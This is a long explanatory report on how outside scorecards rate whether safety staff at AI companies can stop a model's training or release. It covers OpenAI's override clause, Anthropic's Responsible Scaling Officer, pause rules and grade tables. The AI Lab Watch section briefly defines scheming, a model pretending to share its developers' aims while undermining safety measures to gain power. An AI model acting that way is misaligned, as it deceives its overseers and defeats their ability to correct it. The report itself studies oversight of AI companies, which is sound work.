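# Outside scorecards of AI companies' internal safety governance

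## What the scorecards are, and what it would mean for safety advice to bind

An AI safety scorecard is a public comparison in which outsiders rate AI companies on how they handle the dangers of their models. Three have appeared since 2024: AI Lab Watch, the risk management ratings of the French nonprofit SaferAI, and the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. They cover topics from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. All three also bear on whether the safety staff's advice against training or releasing a model is binding when the chief executive wants to go ahead.

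Much of the evidence on that question comes from safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks (such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks) and what it will do when a model reaches set danger levels. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its own, which set up an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, to advise the company's leadership and board. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI.

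Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, working alone and without funding or institutional support. He collected the actions he thought the leading companies should take against extreme risks, turned them into criteria, and scored each company using public information. He acknowledged that this method misses some things. Around the launch, for example, he agreed with a reader that Google probably protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did, but said he had trouble finding objective public criteria that would capture the difference.

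SaferAI's staff have a narrower focus. They rate the safety frameworks themselves as risk management, under four headings: how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. Risk governance matters most here because it covers who owns a risk, who decides, who may challenge the decision and who checks it afterwards.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs the broadest project. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies on that evidence. Most of the evidence was public, but FLI also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered. The three projects are not independent. FLI takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, and it has used Stein-Perlman's tracking of the companies' safety research.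 When two scorecards agree about a company, it may be because they are based on the same evidence.

The editions so far:

- **AI Lab Watch:** first version in 2024, a rebuilt version in 2025, last update on 15 September 2025.
- **SaferAI ratings:** October 2024, July 2025, July 2026.
- **AI Safety Index:** December 2024, July 2025, December 2025, July 2026.

The scorecards drew press attention early, when *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) covered SaferAI's first ratings on 2 October 2024.

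### Five rungs of binding force

"Binding" can mean several things, and a company can truthfully say that it listens to its safety staff while meaning very little by it. It helps to rank the possible meanings by strength and state what evidence would place a company at each level.

1. **Staff may advise.** They can send an opinion upwards, and nobody has to act on it or even read it. An organisation chart or a policy that mentions an advisory group is enough to establish this much.
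2. **A written procedure requires that they be heard.** The procedure governs the go/no-go decision: whether the company may train a model further, use it internally or release it. Skipping the safety review would breach the company's own rules. The evidence is the procedure itself and, for any particular model, a safety review dated before the decision.
3. **Leadership may override the advice but must record it.** An override is a decision by leadership to go against its safety staff or safety committee. Here one would look for a rule obliging leadership to write down its reasons, and for a log of overrides open to someone who does not report to leadership. Even an empty log would be informative if an auditor had confirmed that it was complete.
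4. **A safety officer or committee holds a veto.** The evidence is a clause that makes their consent a condition of going ahead, together with the rules on who can dismiss them. A launch that in fact stopped on their word would be better evidence than either.
5. **A body outside management can stop a release.** This might be a board committee, an auditor or a regulator. Bylaws, a statute or a published order would establish the power.

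A recommendation binds if the decision-makers cannot set it aside, or can do so only through a defined procedure that others can check. Advice on the first two rungs therefore does not bind. Advice on the third binds only if somebody else can read the record, so a log that stays in the chief executive's office would not count.

At the top rung, the power to stop a release may have no connection with what the safety staff advised. The Future of Life Institute records that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release. An outside body stopped the model, but the order doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic had advised against the release, or what would have happened to such advice.

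### The decision chain at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes its rules for these decisions in an appendix to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so readers can follow them step by step. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be still in force in late 2026. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to develop it further, but its *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

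Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated evaluations on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached one of two danger levels, or asks for deeper tests. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing means, while one at the "Critical" level creates unprecedented means of causing it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

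Staff also write a Safeguards Report that describes how the harm could occur, which protections guard against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose others.

Its authority mostly ends there. Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, who makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

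This may not meet even the second rung, although it appears to meet that rung and part of the fifth. OpenAI adds, "for the avoidance of doubt", that leadership can also decide without the group's participation, since the group has no power to "filibuster". If so, a release without the group's advice would not breach the procedure. The same clause also lets the CEO halt a model at once, without waiting for a committee to meet. Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, and members serve one-year terms. The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case.

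The framework can be read more generously, because it contains flat rules as well as procedures. One rule is that a High model must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, so a release would seem to break it if the advisory group finds the safeguards insufficient, whoever approves the release. But although the group assesses sufficiency, leadership makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. A CEO could therefore proceed without breaking the rule by disagreeing with the group about whether the model met it.

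On the third rung, the recorded override, OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. This has some value because an employee could compare the advice with what the company then did. But the framework does not require leadership to explain a departure from the advice.

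OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document published on 28 May to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026), narrows this gap a little. The company now documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "as informed by" the group's recommendations. If OpenAI releases a model against the group's advice, there should therefore be a written justification, but OpenAI is not required to mention the objection in it. OpenAI refers readers to the 2025 appendix for the decision chain.

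On paper, the board has the power to intervene, but nothing in the appendix automatically sends a case to the board committee when leadership rejects the group's advice, so the committee has to notice the rejection or ask about it. In its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group, which would move the company to the fourth rung.

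### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic puts more weight on explaining its reasoning publicly. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes partly redacted Risk Reports. In them it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains whether it believes the benefits justify training or deploying them. It also aims to have independent outsiders review the reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that precedes a model's internal deployment.

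Anthropic's first policy provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, and GovAI notes that the company kept the post in later versions up to 2.2. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the CEO and that officer together made the final decision on a model's danger level and safeguards, and if they decided to proceed, they had to tell the board before acting. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and loosened its pause commitment, among other changes, but the company describes the current governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones.

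For safety staff, two decision-makers are better than one. If Anthropic's CEO cannot proceed without the officer's consent, the officer has a veto, and Anthropic stands a rung or two above OpenAI. If the CEO prevails when they disagree, the officer is a well-placed adviser. Only an actual disagreement between them would show which is true.

Google DeepMind's chain is the hardest of the three to trace. The company had extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment, but the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. The institute recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

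### Why the decisions stay out of sight

In August 2026 OpenAI made the kind of decision these procedures exist for. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

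OpenAI may have paused because of safety advice, but its announcement does not make this clear. The company wrote "we" throughout and did not name who recommended the pause or who decided on it. The Safety Advisory Group may have asked for it, the CEO may have acted alone, or the research staff may have been reacting to a security incident mentioned in the same post.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI paused because a rule required it. If a model reaches Critical hacking ability, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified them when Stein-Perlman reviewed the text in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI did not cite that clause when it explained the pause, and some work on Astra continued under stricter security. In 2025, OpenAI had also expected to revise the framework before any model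 reached the Critical level. When Astra became the first to reach it, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2.

The August post does give staff the power to stop an activity in one situation. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. This power covers a single training run or test, but not a release.

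Ordinary launches reveal even less, because a model released on schedule looks the same from outside whether the safety group approved it, objected and was overruled, or never gave an opinion. The documents that would distinguish these cases are internal. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise what it publishes, and a company's official reasons for a launch are unlikely to include the objections it overruled.

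The Future of Life Institute, one of the graders, concedes that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. Leaks and investigative journalism fill some of the gap, but their accounts are sometimes disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to the news site TNW. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for each risk area all reported to the head of safety. The Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams taking over the risk areas, so the disagreement was about whether that still amounted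 to a team.

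## Scoring by fixed criteria: AI Lab Watch and SaferAI

Outsiders cannot see a chief executive overrule a safety team, so a scorecard has to rely on public evidence. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch and SaferAI both scored companies on a fixed list of criteria and added up the weighted scores. Anyone who disagrees with a result can trace it to a particular criterion and dispute that. But this method misses anything that isn't on the list, and the lists have mostly left out the power to stop a release.

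### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman sorted his criteria into categories and weighted them by how much they matter for safety and how much they reveal about a company. The 2024 version had a category for internal governance, alongside others such as risk assessment, deployment, training and security.

One early critic estimated that about 30% of the governance points went to whistleblower policies and 20% to not using non-disparagement agreements, which forbid staff to criticise the company. Much of the rest seemed to depend on legal form, such as being a nonprofit. The critic asked why a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee earned nothing. He also thought the scores undervalued Google and Microsoft, whose leaders cannot make decisions alone as easily as a startup's can. Stein-Perlman welcomed the feedback but disputed some of the facts. If the critic described the category correctly,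 half the points rewarded protections for people who speak up. Those protections could help news of an override get out, but they don't give safety staff a say over a release.

Another reader wanted companies to get credit for letting the public judge their governance. Stein-Perlman, who preferred objectively checkable criteria, asked what a company could publish to show that its governance was adequate. The reader suggested, among other things, that executives, board members and employees write openly about their disagreements over important policies. That would come close to letting outsiders compare the advice given inside a company with the decision it made.

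The rebuilt site of 2025 has no governance category. AI Lab Watch gave these scores as of 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
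| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** |

"Scheming" here means a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. More than three quarters of Anthropic's 27% score comes from risk assessment and safety research. A company could do well in both areas and still ignore its safety staff whenever they advised against a launch.

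Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights largely judgement calls and says he endorses the words more than the numbers. When he announced the rebuild in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. He replied that they were much better than nothing, that he knew of no better design, and that a more cautious presentation would convey less. Another reader thought it silly to score guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. One of the site's designers said the numbers help people find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

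Readers of the 2024 version had also disagreed about how much a promise should count. The critic of the governance category objected to points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. Another reader complained that the criteria required specific safeguards even for models too weak to need them, and wanted companies to get credit for a credible plan. Stein-Perlman was willing to give credit if a company showed it could implement a safeguard and had a good plan to do so. The second reader then acknowledged that a company might collect points just by saying it will do something.

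Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, though he left open the possibility of returning or handing it over. His scores therefore predate Anthropic's weaker pause commitment of February 2026 and all of OpenAI's actions on Astra.

### SaferAI's first ratings left governance out

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, scoring six companies from 0 to 5. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and gave xAI 0. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that xAI had published almost nothing about risk management and that he hoped it would do so within six months.

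None of these grades measured who makes the decisions within a company. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's staff explained that the rubric had three parts: identifying risks, setting and analysing a tolerance for them, and reducing them. They acknowledged that it left out internal governance, arguing that governance affects performance on everything else, so scoring it separately might count the same strengths twice. That worry is sensible if the aim is one overall grade, but the omission meant that neither OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer earned any points directly.

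SaferAI's main complaint in 2024 was that no company had stated how much risk it would accept, as a probability of a given amount of harm. This does bear on the safety staff's position. The post describes a conversation that SaferAI's staff had often encountered. One person says the planned safeguards are too weak, because a certain threat could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable. More testing of the model won't settle this, because they disagree about how much risk is tolerable. SaferAI argued that critics can't challenge a company's risk tolerance if the company hasn't stated one.

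OpenAI's safety staff are in much the same position, because leadership can accept whatever risk remains. If the company set a numerical limit on risk, leadership could still overrule staff who estimated that the risk exceeded it, but would have to dispute the estimate or admit to exceeding the limit.

### The 65 criteria

SaferAI began rating governance in July 2025, when it replaced its old rubric with 65 criteria under the four present headings, all equally weighted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper by SaferAI staff, sets out the method in full and applies it to twelve companies. The paper came out in December 2025 and has since been revised.

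SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A zero means that the company's framework does not mention the subject, 50% that it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that there is almost no room for improvement. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

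SaferAI also narrowed its evidence. In 2024 it used everything a company published, including research papers and reports on individual models. It now reads only the safety frameworks, reasoning that these are standing commitments and that large companies publish more of everything else. This choice can change how the companies rank. Stelling and colleagues place Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. On AI Lab Watch, which gives credit for published research, Google DeepMind was far ahead of Meta.

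The new rubric also makes changes since 2024 hard to interpret. Anthropic came first again in July 2025 with 35%, and Meta rose from 14% to 22%, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Meta had published a framework in the meantime, so part of its gain may be real. But Anthropic's earlier score of 2.2 out of 5 converts to 44%, and its apparent fall to 35% may be due as much to the new rubric as to anything Anthropic did.

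The table shows the criteria most relevant to who can stop a release. It combines SaferAI's governance sheet, published in July by the Future of Life Institute (2025), with the scores in the paper. An arrow marks a change from the sheet to the paper. The row on halting development uses only the paper's scores.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
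| Protocols for go/no-go decisions (C49) | 75% | 50% → 75% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| People who can challenge management (C54) | 25% | 75% → 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Executive risk officer (C51) | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Committee advising management (C52) | 10% | 90% | 90% → 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Hold on development until safeguards suffice (C27) | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| **Risk governance total** | **48% → 49%** | **38% → 35%** | **16% → 12%** | **15%** | **23% → 16%** |

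OpenAI did not replace its framework between the two rounds, yet its score for go/no-go protocols rose by 25 points and its score for challenging management fell by 25. The raters must have judged the same text differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between neighbouring scores is not always sharp, so a one-step difference between two companies probably means little.

Google DeepMind's score for an advisory committee fell from 90% to 10% because its framework became less specific. Version 2 named three internal councils, and version 3 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI's method requires it to mark a company down for lost detail, so the score would be the same whether the councils still work as before or have lost their role. The paper's summary of Google DeepMind still praises the three councils.

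xAI's total fell after a similar rewrite. Its February 2025 draft said what the company "would" do, and the August version mostly said what it "may" do. The draft had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, for instance, and the later text only allowed for it.

### How much a veto would be worth

The weights determine how far any of this affects a company's overall score. Governance is a quarter of the total, decision-making is a quarter of governance, and the go/no-go criterion is a quarter of decision-making:

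0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0156, or about 1.6% of the total.

Advice and challenge make up a fifth of governance, divided equally among six criteria. The criterion on people who can challenge management therefore counts for 0.25 × 0.20 × 1/6, or about 0.8%. The hold on development belongs to risk analysis, where it carries more weight:

0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.0325, or 3.25%.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI take away leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This change would most directly affect OpenAI's scores for go/no-go protocols and for challenging management. Full marks on both would raise its overall score of 33% by about 0.8 percentage points. By comparison, measures against model theft count for almost 4.4% of the total, and Amazon leads on those partly because it names its encryption standards.

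This is reasonable, since SaferAI's ratings cover risk management as a whole and model theft is a serious risk. But the overall score doesn't measure the safety team's power. Even the governance total includes audits, workplace culture and information shared with governments, and a company can score higher on those without giving its safety staff more authority.

### What the criteria ask

None of the 65 criteria asks whether leadership can override safety advice, or whether it ever has. The nearest ones ask for something else:

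- **Go/no-go protocols:** a clear description of how the company makes its main development and deployment decisions, and on what basis.
- **Advisory committee:** a body with enough expertise that meets regularly and advises management on risk.
- **Challenge:** people with risk expertise who can challenge management's decisions.
- **Board oversight:** ideally a board committee on risk, or at least an active role for the board.

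A framework could meet the go/no-go criterion by stating plainly that the chief executive decides everything. OpenAI's comes fairly close to doing so and scores 75%. The criterion rewards clarity about who decides, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure whether the decision-maker has to follow advice. In discussing OpenAI's 50% for challenging management, the raters do point out that leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. This may have affected that score, but only through the raters' judgement, since the checklist does not mention overrides.

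SaferAI's criterion for an executive risk officer calls for someone who oversees the risk process without owning the risks, because a person who makes the decisions is badly placed to check them independently. Anthropic's officer approves training and deployment decisions, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belongs with the decision-makers or with those who challenge them, but they still gave it 75%. An officer with a real veto takes part in the decision, which fits poorly with SaferAI's model. A company that wanted a perfect score might therefore do better to appoint a well-staffed adviser whom the chief executive could overrule.

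The criterion on holding development comes closer to a binding rule. It measures whether a company commits to pausing when it cannot show that its safeguards are sufficient. If such a rule is precise enough, safety staff don't need a veto, because their finding triggers the pause. No framework scores above 50%, and four of the five companies in the table get that score despite very different wording. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its Critical level. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". The equal scores seem hard to defend, because xAI's wording is barely a commitment.

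### Twelve frameworks compared

The twelve companies' overall scores run from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into an imaginary company, which scores 54% overall. The gap between this composite and the median is widest in risk governance, where the composite scores 75% and the median is 20%.

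They suggest this is because AI companies can copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had, whereas good methods for measuring the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. If so, weak governance is largely a choice. A less flattering explanation for the high scores, which the paper also mentions, is that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out their promises, so ambitious promises are less of a burden to them. The Emirati company G42 comes second on governance with 38%. It is the only company with a proper risk committee at management level, and it scores 90% on that criterion. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

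Naver, a South Korean internet company, shows that a low total can hide a high score on one criterion. It scores 10% overall and 18% on governance, but 90% for board oversight, the same as OpenAI. Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee, which on paper makes it one of the more binding arrangements. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision after leadership has made it. Naver's rule looks stronger for stopping a release, because nothing would go ahead until the board had decided.

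Most of the other frameworks are vaguer. Many use phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and according to the paper, it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. When a framework names someone, it is usually an executive, as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company may also do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a safety report, although its framework had promised to share test results. Only an independent audit could show whether a company does more or less than it has written. Anthropic had committed to outside reviews about once a year, limited to whether it followed its own procedures. The paper counts that limit as a weakness because such reviews don't assess whether the safeguards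 work. For overrides, though, a check on procedure could be just what is needed, if the procedure required leadership to record them.

Relying on documents is less of a handicap in scoring governance than in scoring computer security, for example. A company may have excellent security and sensibly keep the details secret. But an unwritten custom of deferring to the safety team does not make its advice binding, because the chief executive can drop the custom at any time. If a framework has no rule making the advice binding, that is fairly good evidence that it isn't, although the company may have a stricter internal policy that it has shown to an auditor. A rule in the framework is weaker evidence that the advice is binding, because the company may not follow the rule.

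The paper's scores apply to the frameworks of 2025, including Anthropic's version 2.2, and predate SaferAI's own update of July 2026.

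## Grading by expert panel: the FLI AI Safety Index

SaferAI's checklist has no item on overrides, so a rater who thinks they matter has almost nowhere to record that view. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives its reviewers more freedom to read the evidence on each company, award letter grades, and mark a company down for whatever they find most serious. In July 2026, several reviewers objected that safety bodies lack binding authority. But outsiders can't tell how much this objection lowered any company's grade, because reviewers choose their own weights and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential.

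### How the panel arrives at a grade

FLI staff choose the companies and indicators, then compile grading sheets with their findings on each company for each indicator. Each reviewer then grades the companies in the domains he or she knows best. The scale is absolute, so in principle every company could fail.

Staff convert the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, down to 0 for an F) and average the reviewers' grades in each of six domains. The overall score is the average of the six. For Anthropic, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the sum was:

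(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) / 6 = 2.13, a C.

A company gets the highest letter grade whose minimum score it reaches. OpenAI's 2.28 in July 2026 was therefore a C, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

FLI cannot verify what the companies say, so its entries on who makes decisions at a company usually summarize that company's own policy, except where journalists or a court have uncovered other information.

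### December 2024: the override was already on file

The first edition covered six companies and 42 indicators. "Decision making" was one of eight indicators under Safety Frameworks. FLI staff could fill it in for only three companies, because Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had not published a framework.

For OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute recorded much the same decision-making chain as today's, in which the CEO could decide without regard for the Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer already decided together. They had to inform both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that has no financial stake in the company and selects some of its directors. Google DeepMind's entry listed a "response plan" for dangerous models without identifying who would approve it.

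A pause rule can bind leadership even where a committee can't, and OpenAI's rule at the time was fairly categorical. It could release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing only those at "high" or lower. The advisory group rated the o1 model medium for persuasion and for weapons of mass destruction, the highest rating that still allowed a release. Leadership therefore had nothing to override, whereas a "high" rating would have tested whether it would follow the rule.

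The other two companies' rules gave them more discretion. If Anthropic's required safeguards weren't ready, the CEO and the officer could approve simpler interim measures. The company would withdraw or delete the model only if those measures were insufficient. Google DeepMind would pause development "or implement additional protocols". The reviewers found that none of the three companies had defined its pauses specifically enough.

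The "Adherence" indicator covers how a company makes sure it follows its own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to show redacted reports to staff, and OpenAI's promise also covered the resulting decisions. Anthropic's staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the officer was involved. FLI staff found nothing relevant for Google DeepMind.

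The Index's closest example of a company overruling a safety body appears under "Internal review". OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability. The board formally had a veto, the fourth rung, but Microsoft admitted that it had run a trial deployment of GPT-4 without waiting for the board's permission. The board had apparently not answered yet, so Microsoft skipped a review rather than rejecting advice. The Future of Life Institute had no further details about the board.

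FLI staff also recorded a dispute over computing power at OpenAI. The company had pledged a specific amount to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left in 2024 and said that leadership had denied it access to computing resources. This suggests that leadership could break a promise to safety staff, though the dispute did not concern a particular release.

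The entries on boards of directors matter because a board can only restrain a chief executive who doesn't control it. Mark Zuckerberg held 61.1% of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk was xAI's sole director. OpenAI's board had an independent majority and could reverse release decisions. It had fired Sam Altman, the CEO, in November 2023, but he returned within days as board members left. A former member later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, while an independent investigation found that his conduct did not require his removal. If the former member is right, the board's power to reverse decisions was weaker than it appeared, because directors can't reverse a decision they don't know about.

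FLI's questionnaire for this edition had 85 questions. In one, FLI asked how a company's safety teams could influence the organisation, giving reports, a seat on an executive committee and veto power as examples. This question addresses the issue more directly than any of SaferAI's criteria. FLI also asked whether the board could veto a large deployment, what powers any internal review body had, who appointed its members, and whether internal auditors reported directly to the board.

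Only xAI and Zhipu AI engaged with the questionnaire. xAI reported that its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, attended various meetings to oversee developments, which would put him on the first rung. Zhipu AI had a risk committee made up of a director, the CEO and a vice-president. Such a committee seems unlikely to stop a release the CEO wanted.

The grades hardly reflect the differences in decision power. For Safety Frameworks, OpenAI, which has a detailed procedure and an explicit override, and Google DeepMind, which doesn't name a decision-maker, both got a D-, with scores of 0.90 and 0.80. The grading scale may partly explain this. An A required a framework that outsiders could reliably enforce, but no level of the scale mentioned who inside the company decides.

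### July 2025: why Anthropic got an A- for governance and a C for its framework

For the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute cut the number of indicators to 33 and added the Chinese company DeepSeek. It dropped the separate indicators for the board and for internal review. The Governance & Accountability domain now had five indicators: lobbying on safety regulation, the company's legal structure and mandate, and three on whistleblowing. Decision power came under "Risk Governance", one of four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain.

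The split explains Anthropic's two very different grades. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. FLI saw this structure as a sign of commitment to good governance, so Anthropic did well in the governance domain even though it had not yet published its whistleblowing policy. The C was for its safety framework, including how it identifies, analyses and treats risks and who makes decisions about them.

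A company's legal structure has some effect on whether its safety staff's advice is binding. Directors with a duty to the public have better grounds for backing a worried safety team than directors who answer only to shareholders. But a structure that lets a company put safety first doesn't require it to follow the team's advice.

Anthropic got an A- for governance and OpenAI got a C-, but both got a C in the domain that covered how much say safety staff had in decisions.

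The table gives the grades in both domains for the companies that FLI graded in at least two of these three editions.

| Company | Safety Frameworks: Dec 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 | Governance: Dec 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | B- | C+ | A- | B |
| OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | D+ | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C | D+ | D | C- |
| Meta | F | D+ | C- | D- | D- | D+ |
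| xAI | F | D+ | D | F | C- | F |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | F | F | D- | D | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | F | not graded | D+ | F |

Small grade changes between editions may reflect the reviewers more than the companies. OpenAI's framework grade rose from C to C+ between July 2025 and July 2026, although the company was still using its April 2025 framework. Anthropic's rose from C to B- even though the company had loosened its pause commitment in the meantime, which one reviewer thought had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Only four people served on both panels, which had six members in 2025 and seven in 2026.

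### July 2026: the reviewers name the gap

In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had an overall grade of C+, Google DeepMind had a C, and Meta and xAI had a D. By July 2026, OpenAI had fallen to a C and xAI to an F, while Meta had risen to a D+. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's grades had not changed.

For the July edition, the Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from December and added two, on safety incidents and military use. The governance domain now had even less to do with who can stop a release. Lobbying had moved to another domain, leaving only legal structure and the three whistleblowing indicators. Whistleblowing was also the subject of 16 of the questionnaire's 35 questions.

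Under Safety Frameworks, however, multiple reviewers objected that binding authority and independent oversight were weak. The table lists their objections alongside what FLI staff recorded about who makes decisions.

| Company | Who approves a release | Reviewers' objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Leadership can override the group |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No clear decision-making authority and no audit mechanism |
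| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | No specified board power over deployment |
| xAI | Nobody named | No defined decision-making authority, and no advisory, audit or oversight body |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO | None reported on this point |

In 2025, FLI advised OpenAI to rebuild its safety teams and keep the strengths of its non-profit governance. FLI later recommended that OpenAI remove the override, which FLI's own staff had noted in the first edition.

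Google DeepMind's rule is better than the objection suggests, at least on paper. The company releases a model externally only after its governance function has found the remaining risk acceptable. A body independent of the executives could use this rule to veto a release, but the framework doesn't say who performs the governance function, so it could be the executives themselves.

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves releases and also oversees the whole process of testing and reducing risks. The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out that process under the Chief AI Officer's supervision, so a director who advised against a release would be advising their own boss. The framework does not specify any power for the board to intervene.

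xAI has the least to bind anyone. Its framework allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test has revealed, without naming who would weigh them. The reviewers called its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Anthropic's absence from the criticism is a little surprising. Under version 3.2 of its policy, which the panel graded, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on training and deployment, but the CEO makes the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. It sounds as though the CEO would prevail in a disagreement, but the evidence sheet is not conclusive. If so, the officer's position is closer to that of OpenAI's advisory group than the grades suggest.

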